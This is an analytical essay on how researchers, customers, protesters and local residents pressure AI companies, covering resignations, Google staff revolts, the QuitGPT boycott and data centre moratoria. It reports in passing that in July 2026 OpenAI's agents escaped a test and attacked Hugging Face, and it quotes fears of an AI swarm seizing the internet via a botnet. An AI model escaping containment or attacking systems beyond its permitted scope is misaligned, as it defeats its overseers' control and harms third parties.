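A frontier AI company can ignore 200 marchers because it needs nothing from them, but it depends on its researchers and customers, who can withdraw their labour or money. The economist Albert Hirschman described their options in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice.

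Managers listen more carefully to critics who might leave. Actual departures can weaken internal criticism, though, because the people who care and complain most about a problem tend to go first. Hirschman also noticed that some people can never fully leave. Parents who take their child out of a bad state school still have to live among the people it educates. Similarly, an AI researcher who resigns because she fears human extinction still faces that risk after she leaves, which gives her a reason to stay and argue. But Hirschman warned that officials can use this reasoning to justify staying indefinitely, because the worse a policy gets, the more they feel they are needed.

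### When leaving does more than staying

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and companies pay heavily to hire them. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that would pay that much for one researcher presumably expects to lose about as much if one quits. In Luders's terms, a handful of researchers can impose a higher disruption cost than a crowd can.

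A resignation has to meet fairly demanding conditions to do more good than staying. People outside the company have to notice it and learn the reasons. The person has to be hard to replace, and the remaining colleagues have to be able to act, for example by refusing to work on a project. Jan Leike was well known and hard to replace when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, but OpenAI dissolved his team, so the colleagues best placed to take up his complaint no longer worked together.

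Companies can also try to keep the reasons for a resignation secret. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In May the news site Vox revealed the terms. OpenAI's employees were furious, partly because they held the same kind of shares. Within days the company said it would not take anyone's vested shares and began releasing former staff from the agreements. Kokotajlo's refusal worked quickly because his colleagues could have lost shares too and OpenAI could give way without changing its models.

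### Two revolts at Google

Google's staff have twice tried to make the company give up a government contract. The first was Project Maven, in which Google wrote software for the American military that identified objects in drone footage. The second is Project Nimbus, in which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government.

| | Project Maven | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
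| Value | About $9 million to Google at first; internal emails mentioned up to $250 million a year later | $1.2 billion, shared with Amazon |
| Length | Due to expire in March 2019 | Seven years from 2021, with options to extend |
| Google's way out | Decline to renew | None without breaking the contract |
| Staff action | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations in 2018 | Open letters from 2021, sit-ins at two offices in 2024 |
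| Google's response | Let the contract expire and published a pledge not to build AI for weapons | Dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract |

Contract terms explain part of the difference. Google could end its work on Maven by letting the contract expire. Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the Nimbus terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott. According to documents the Guardian reported on in October 2025, the companies also may not restrict how Israeli agencies use their products, even if an agency breaks the usual terms of service. Microsoft was not part of Nimbus, and its standard terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, so it could enforce its own rules without breaking a contract. Its staff had been protesting too, and in September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian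 reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

The contract is only part of the explanation, because Google could have broken it and paid damages. Nimbus was also worth far more than Maven's first contract, and Google's staff were probably more divided over Israel than over drones. They also had less bargaining power. In 2018 a Google engineer could easily find another job, but by 2024 the company had cut 12,000 jobs and its managers were much more willing to fire people. Sit-ins gave managers a reason to do so that signing a petition would not have.

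The staff's victory over Maven was smaller and shorter-lived than it first seemed. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies, and Palantir, a data-analysis firm that did not share the staff's objections, turned Maven into a much larger system. The voluntary pledge the staff had won from Google did have some effect at first. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. But Google dropped its promise not to build weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. That December, the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on its new AI platform.

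### The summer before Jacob Coxon resigned

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). A week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the American government.

The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* put the number of signatories that day at more than 1,100. They included Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies responded sympathetically. The petition was an unusual staff revolt because some of the companies' leaders had signed it. Nobody threatened to resign or stop work. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories wanted the means to slow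 down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The modest wording let people sign even if they disagreed about the size of the danger, and let companies support the petition without changing their plans.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its training, which Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connects with the escape. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and expand its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

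### From a resignation to an essay in four days

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Coxon had resigned from an AI company once before, with far less effect. According to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal interview, he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a better reputation for safety. OpenAI lost a researcher and its main rival gained one, so the move probably didn't change the speed of the race. At Anthropic he found that the safety work was sincere, but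 he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and he left the industry.

In the same posts, Coxon urged researchers who stayed to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He suggested pacing agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some kinds of progress. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he admitted his departure alone would not slow the race. He was probably right, since Anthropic could hire another pretraining researcher, and any influence he had came from what he said as he left.

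MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* suggests that they spread far beyond the usual audience because many people were already angry about data centres and distrusted the companies, and because the Hugging Face hack had made the technical danger seem real to them.

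On the Wednesday, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger stayed at the company, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the exchange as two people drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts. Hubinger's statement may have undermined Anthropic's reassurances more than Coxon's did, because a company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled. It also shows that an insider can sometimes speak freely without resigning, at least at a company whose chief executive says similar things.

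Some of their colleagues had been saying the same in private. In *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, Isaac and Conger report that one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. Six people told Isaac and Conger that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with several rivals. On Thursday two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their own warnings, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

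In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) based his case on two developments that had changed his mind: AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face hack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also thought research during a delay would now be productive, because current models are advanced enough to reveal how alignment fails. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

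He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae, an Argentine news site, observed that this step let outsiders watch the company but did not slow it down, and that everything that would slow it down depended on others.

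Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman and Elon Musk both quickly backed Amodei but neither endorsed the whole plan, although Altman promised to admit evaluators. Two days later Altman wrote that progress would remain fast but should be slower than it could be, in posts that Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) translated into Portuguese. The governments whose help the plan required were less enthusiastic. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

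### Whether Coxon changed anything

Amodei's essay may not have been a response to Coxon, although it appeared four days after Coxon resigned and agreed with much of what he had said. Amodei did not mention him, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), both Anthropic and Altman had talked earlier in the summer about slowing down. Most importantly, OpenAI had held back its own training three weeks before Coxon said anything in public, and it had an obvious reason to do so because it had just lost control of its agents.

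Amodei's explanation therefore fits the order of events better. He had as much reason to play down a resignation as to play down a protest, but he did not need Coxon to tell him about the hack or about how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR's researchers had also begun studying that acceleration inside Anthropic on 12 August, so the company was already letting outsiders look closely at its work before Coxon left.

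Coxon may still have affected the timing and tone. His posts gave nervous employees an occasion to press their managers. The jump in PauseAI's sign-ups that week suggests that the posts also prepared the public for a chief executive who wanted to slow down. The essay became international news in September, whereas in June it might have interested only a few thousand specialists. Showing that he had a larger effect would require an earlier draft of the essay or messages between Anthropic's executives, and neither is public.

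Other critics suspect commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. Karpf's objection to Amodei setting the pace does not depend on Amodei being insincere. Isaac and Conger report pressures against slowing down. Both Anthropic and OpenAI planned to go public, and both feared that an agreement to slow down would break antitrust law. Prospective investors might also have disliked hearing that a fast-growing company would grow more slowly.

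### The training delay of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he called for federal laws to restrain frontier companies and said Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

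Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

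Sceptics object that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer, points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its share filing on 26 October as a risk that might cost investors money, but after the flotation the delay was treated as evidence of responsible leadership. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

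Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The blog's other complaint, that Amodei's warnings keep coinciding with launches and fundraising, is less persuasive. A company that releases a model every couple of months and goes public in the same year can hardly avoid publishing warnings close to one or the other. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei by noting that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work, which would be a sacrifice however long the delay lasted.

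The six-week delay seems to have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled its effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the company can use what it learns when pretraining starts.

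The 14-day wait looks more useful, because it interrupts the cycle in which each model helps build the next. The group estimates that if Anthropic waited 14 days with every new model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they don't count the security improvements Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks for. Lifland's group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

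Nothing in the public record connects the delay to Coxon. In Part 2, though, Amodei describes a quieter kind of exit that puts pressure on rivals. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is exit in Hirschman's sense, but the recruits also give their reason, so a rival can respond by copying the practice. Coxon wanted something no single company would offer, so no rival could win him back by improving its terms.

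### QuitGPT and the dispute with the Pentagon

Customers are less scarce than researchers, so a boycott needs very large numbers of people. The most prominent attempt to boycott an AI company followed a dispute over military contracts in early 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control, but the Pentagon refused. At the end of February, OpenAI signed its own deal and replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier. On 5 March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and gave military contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

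QuitGPT, a campaign to persuade people to cancel ChatGPT, had begun a few weeks earlier, partly over a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political committee. The military deal gave it a far bigger audience. Reddit posts about leaving ChatGPT got tens of thousands of upvotes, but only about three dozen people came to a protest outside OpenAI on 3 March, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Some of them chalked "Quit your job!" on the street, which suggests that they too thought OpenAI's staff had more power over the company than its customers did.

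The campaign claimed well over a million participants, but it counted people who had made a pledge or shared a post as well as those who had cancelled. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. That estimate covers only one day, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription. The number of paying customers who left is not public.

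If a million people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $240 million a year, only about 1 per cent of its revenue. Platformer reports that its annualised revenue had reached $25 billion by the end of February, up from $21.4 billion two months earlier. At that rate of growth, OpenAI would have made up the loss in about four days.

OpenAI nevertheless changed the contract. On 2 March Altman announced new wording against using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The protest took place the next day, so it cannot have caused that change. When the new wording failed to reassure people, OpenAI reportedly resumed negotiations to add further safeguards.

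Pressure from OpenAI's staff probably mattered more than the loss of subscribers. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter asking their employers to insist on the same limits as Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal on 7 March. In a leaked memo, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees", and he dismissed its safeguards as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Amodei was an angry competitor and apologised for the memo's tone, but his account still implies that OpenAI's managers were worried about their staff.

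Most of the customers who left seem to have gone to Anthropic, whose chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's American app store that weekend. Several of the protesters told Platformer that they already used it. One had felt pushed to switch to Google's Gemini, although Google had a Pentagon contract too. The military was also using Claude to analyse data for strikes on Iran, and Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because the model was not yet reliable enough to control them. People who left ChatGPT to avoid paying for military AI had therefore mostly moved their money to another supplier of it. They rewarded a company for refusing two particular uses while its refusal was costing it government business. But for anyone who wanted frontier development to slow down, the boycott only moved subscriptions from one leading company to another.

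## Refusing the technology and blocking data centres

Most of the people who quit ChatGPT in 2026 switched to another company's chatbot. They objected to OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, but not to chatbots. A more thorough refusal starts from the view that certain systems should not exist, however carefully they are built.

In the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019), a group of feminist scholars paired each thing they refuse with something they commit to instead. They refuse ethics codes that let the makers of a system escape responsibility, for example, and commit to an ethics that tries to shift power. Dan McQuillan, a computing lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, goes further in *Resisting AI* (2022). He argues that machine learning sorts people by statistical correlation, which lets institutions ration and exclude without explaining themselves. In his view, better data would only make the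 sorting more efficient. He wants workers' and people's councils to decide what technology they need, if any. On this view, someone who advises the police on using face recognition fairly has already accepted that the police should have it.

Refusals differ in scope. A city that bans its police from using face recognition refuses one use of the technology, and its residents can still unlock their phones with their faces. Neighbours who vote down a data centre refuse one system. A researcher who declines a place on a company's ethics board refuses a process, and may not object to the product. McQuillan comes close to refusing an industry. A company can respond to the police ban by selling to other customers, but it has no concession to offer that would satisfy McQuillan.

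The usual reply to refusal is that others will build the system anyway, and build it worse without the critics' advice. This is a good reply to people who control nothing the builders need, such as a scholar whose refusal to join an ethics board delays nobody. It is weaker against a town council, which can stop a billion-dollar project by refusing to rezone a field.

### What became of the face recognition bans

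Advice and refusal can start from the same evidence, as they did with face recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The companies soon improved their software, while campaigners used the figures to argue for bans. The improvement could not satisfy people who objected to being identified at all, since a more accurate program identifies more people in a crowd.

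San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Portland also stopped private businesses from using it in places open to the public. These three bans have lasted, but others have not. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and loosened it in 2022 to let police search for suspects in violent crimes. Virginia all but banned local police from using face recognition in 2021 and reversed itself a year later. Both changed course while politicians were worried about crime. Police can also get around bans that remain in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

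The companies made their own promises in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year and extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until Congress regulated the technology, and it also barred them from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition in 2024.

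These promises have lasted longer than Google's pledge on weapons, but the companies gave up less than they seemed to. Microsoft said at the time that it had no American police customers for the product. In 2023 IBM took a contract with the British Home Office for a biometric system that would include face matching. Clearview AI made no such promise and kept selling to the police. Customers can easily buy software from someone else, so a refusal by a few suppliers mainly changes who gets the business. A data centre, by contrast, needs a physical site, and the people who live there usually have some say.

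### How residents stop a data centre

A data centre developer typically needs suitably zoned land, site plan approval, water and sewer connections and a very large supply of electricity, and residents can object to each. They rarely try to ban data centres outright, because a permanent ban on a lawful use of land would almost certainly fail in court, as Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains. Councils instead adopt a moratorium, a temporary halt while they work out rules. Most moratoria cover zoning or planning approval, but one utility authority refused data centres water and sewer service at the request of all the municipalities that govern it.

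A council can act quickly when many residents attend a meeting. In February 2026 more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, held in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the site's permitted uses and restored the park originally planned there. The proposal had been public for less than two weeks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). By October more than 300 cities, towns and counties had imposed bans or moratoria.

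Developers can sue when a council blocks a data centre. A court may overturn a moratorium if the council had no power to adopt it or failed to give proper notice, and may overturn a permit refusal if officials relied on neighbours' complaints and put no evidence on the record. Residents therefore need hydrologists and grid engineers, as well as public opposition, for a refusal to survive in court. Developers have already won some of these disputes, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, where construction began weeks after a local vote against it. Before suing, some developers offer residents money. In Pennsylvania, one offered households $10,000 each to support a project that had already been rejected, a resident said in UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania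 data center projects halted or delayed*.

Residents can also bypass their council by putting limits on data centres to a vote. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. The consultancy Rosebud, cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), counted 44 restrictive measures approved, 21 of them in Ohio. Both counts have one exception, a measure that Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) places in Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Opponents of the industry say that it outspent them by about 100 to 1.

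Many of the measures are modest, however. A typical one caps a facility's electricity demand at 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. State law also often protects projects that already have approval.

### The counts and the counters

Three firms publish national figures on blocked projects, and they count different things.

| Counter | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
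| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | Not given | About $130 billion |
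| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped after community opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

The first-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) draws on a continuous survey of officials, regulatory filings and local news. Its total is probably too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment. According to Relae's figures, reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), local governments formally rejected seven of the projects and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

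For the same three months, Heatmap's total is twice Relae's. Both totals rely on the spending plans developers announced, so one very large proposal can account for much of the gap. Data Center Watch and Heatmap also have a commercial interest in alarming totals, which help advertise their services. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients assess political risks to data centres, and Heatmap sells its data to subscribers. But most of their customers could lose money by relying on false figures, and all three firms agree that opposition is stopping projects worth tens of billions of dollars a quarter.

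### From town halls to state capitals

New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order halting projects that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that officials are using the pause to study the effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. Lawmakers who think the order is too weak have sent a stricter bill towards Hochul's desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Heatmap refers to a state-level moratorium in Texas, though the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, was still promising in November to halt new projects.

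More states may follow in 2027. Arizona's Democrats plan to take up a moratorium in January, though more than 100 data centres are already in development there (Boan's *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* (2026)). New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office. When Micaela Lara Cadena and three other legislators proposed a moratorium there in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". By December its supporters included Nathan Small, an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. Lara Cadena accused such new supporters of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them" (KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026)). Small answered that he had listened to his constituents. Both accounts may be true, and the rules that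 follow the pause will show how far the new supporters are willing to restrict data centres.

The United States has no national moratorium on data centres. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to create one. It had few supporters in Congress in July (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks after the election, however, several leading House Democrats called for a national halt (Times Republican, 2026, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*). President Trump supports the construction boom and could veto any such law. His administration wants to offer developers federal land, partly to avoid state and local opposition (American Journal News, 2026, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*).

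### Whether the computers go somewhere else

After a data centre is cancelled, the developer may build it in the next county or not at all. The published totals count both outcomes as cancellations and do not record what the developer did with the money.

There are signs that data centre construction in America is both slowing and moving elsewhere. 10/12 Industry Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* summarises figures from the property firm CBRE. American capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 a year later, a drop of about 6 per cent and the first since 2020. CBRE blamed delays over permits, zoning and power, and found that construction was shifting to places with more available land. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports, from Heatmap's data, that local opposition led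 to the cancellation of at least 25 projects in 2025, which together would have drawn 4.7 gigawatts. This figure is not directly comparable with the capacity under construction, because proposals cost little to make and many of the cancelled projects would have taken years to build or failed for other reasons.

Opposition is only one cause of construction delays. Developers planned 16 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide for 2026, but only 5 gigawatts were under construction early in the year, according to figures from the research firm Sightline Climate in Latitude Media (2026). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists shortages of power and grid equipment among the causes. Developers may blame local opposition when the real problem was getting a grid connection, or the reverse.

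Nothing suggests that the world's total computing capacity has shrunk. Heatmap expects the largest American technology companies to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 on data centres and AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Local opposition has probably slowed capacity growth, but nobody can yet separate its effect from that of a shortage of electrical transformers.

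For people worried about superintelligence, the size and location of blocked projects matter more than their number. Epoch AI estimates that 86 sites hold about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The New Brunswick proposal was for a building of 27,000 square feet, and its defeat will not have delayed a frontier model. Moratoria on new construction also tend to spare the giant campuses already being built. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said after the election that local measures would mostly not affect existing projects (UA.News' *Sanders calls for US moratorium on data centers*).

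Companies can also build abroad. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital. If American opposition drove the largest clusters there, Congress would find them harder to regulate. However, data centres also meet resistance in some other countries. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites, and that residents of one district of Seoul had protested against a data centre for 172 days by mid-August.

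### Whether safety groups should join in

The campaign against data centres has large numbers of angry supporters in almost every congressional district, which the AI safety movement lacks. Some safety advocates want to join it. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. He attributes job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centres to the same cause, a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody.

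John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The Transformer article illustrates the point with an imaginary family in Ohio. A data centre is going up behind the local school, the father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. This family already has several reasons, apart from superintelligence, to want AI companies restrained. A 2025 poll gives Sherman's argument some support. Extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, so a movement that talks only about extinction starts with few recruits.

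Data centre moratoria and child-safety bills draw crowds, but the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that they make good policy and expects legislators to drop extinction risk from whatever they finally pass. He also thinks the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could destroy both. Sherman's career shows how quickly credibility can be lost. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

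PauseAI keeps to the single demand of a pause, avoids party politics and refuses to associate itself with general hostility to AI. Its leaders fear that the industry will portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents, and that PauseAI would lose its standing with legislators if they grouped it with those opponents. They also want to avoid allies who might turn violent. This separation is hard to maintain at protests, where PauseAI's British branch has marched with Pull the Plug.

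Leicht's fear applies to most of the local campaigns' demands. The Colorado legislator Junie Joseph, who is drafting a moratorium on the largest data centres, says "the concern is not about the technology itself" (KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026)). A developer could meet many residents' objections by paying for its own power plant and recycling its cooling water. Those residents would then stop campaigning, and the company could still train any model it liked at the site.

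The national campaign has moved in McCoy's direction. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders put experts' warnings of catastrophe first among the findings in a draft of the bill. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, a Common Dreams opinion piece from a partner of the environmental group Food & Water Watch, calls for the moratorium and a ban on superintelligence in the same sentence. The Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari did much the same after the election. In these cases extinction risk has remained part of the argument, and environmental campaigners have helped bring it to people the safety groups had never reached.

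Safety advocates who join a campaign for a data-centre moratorium have most reason to argue about when the moratorium should end. Under the Sanders bill, construction could resume only once Congress had acted on the dangers of AI. New York's moratorium is due to last one year, and the studies Hochul ordered cover electricity, water, air and the climate.

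## How protest and negotiation affect each other

Holly Elmore argues that protesters help the people who negotiate with AI companies, because a company that fears a public campaign has more reason to talk. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI thinks blockades do the opposite, by letting the companies present their opponents as criminals. Sociologists call both possibilities the radical flank effect, which Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines as the harm or benefit that a movement's radicals bring to the reputation and effectiveness of its moderates.

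A group is radical or moderate only in comparison with others, so how it is seen can change even if it acts as before. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), in *The Radical Flank Revisited*, give the example of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which worked for legal and political change. Many Americans thought the NAACP was radical until groups such as the Black Panthers organised armed patrols, after which the NAACP looked moderate.

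### Who paid for the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study the effect systematically. Many people believed that Black radicals had damaged the civil rights movement in the 1960s by provoking white Americans. If so, outsiders should have given less money to the moderate organisations as the radicals became more prominent. According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a critical review of Haines's book, Haines tested this using the organisations' "exogenous income", the money they received from outside sources such as churches, trade unions, foundations, corporations and the government.

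Haines found that white donors gave the moderates more, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest. The summary lists Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals and the NAACP among the moderates. The radicals did not always share in the money. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee lost much of its white support after it adopted the slogan of Black Power in 1966.

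Some donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates as an alternative to the radicals. Others may have seen police dogs attacking children on television and sent a cheque to the best-known organisation. Only giving for the first reason counts as a radical flank effect in the strict sense, and donation totals cannot separate the two motives. Donations also do not show that the moderates won more from Congress or employers.

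Radicals have also hurt moderates. When some opponents of abortion burned down American clinics, politicians used the arson to discredit peaceful anti-abortion groups. Grandy and Hiatt also cite a study of animal rights campaigns in Britain, where the media treated moderates and radicals alike and the whole movement lost influence. They count only a few notable studies that found such harm, and more that found a benefit. Researchers may have looked harder for benefits, though, or picked movements that were already winning.

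### A threat from one group and an offer from another

The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, organised protests and a boycott against the office-supplies chain Staples for buying from companies that were destroying Indonesian forests. Staples responded by working with the Environmental Defense Fund, a more moderate group that it found easier to deal with.

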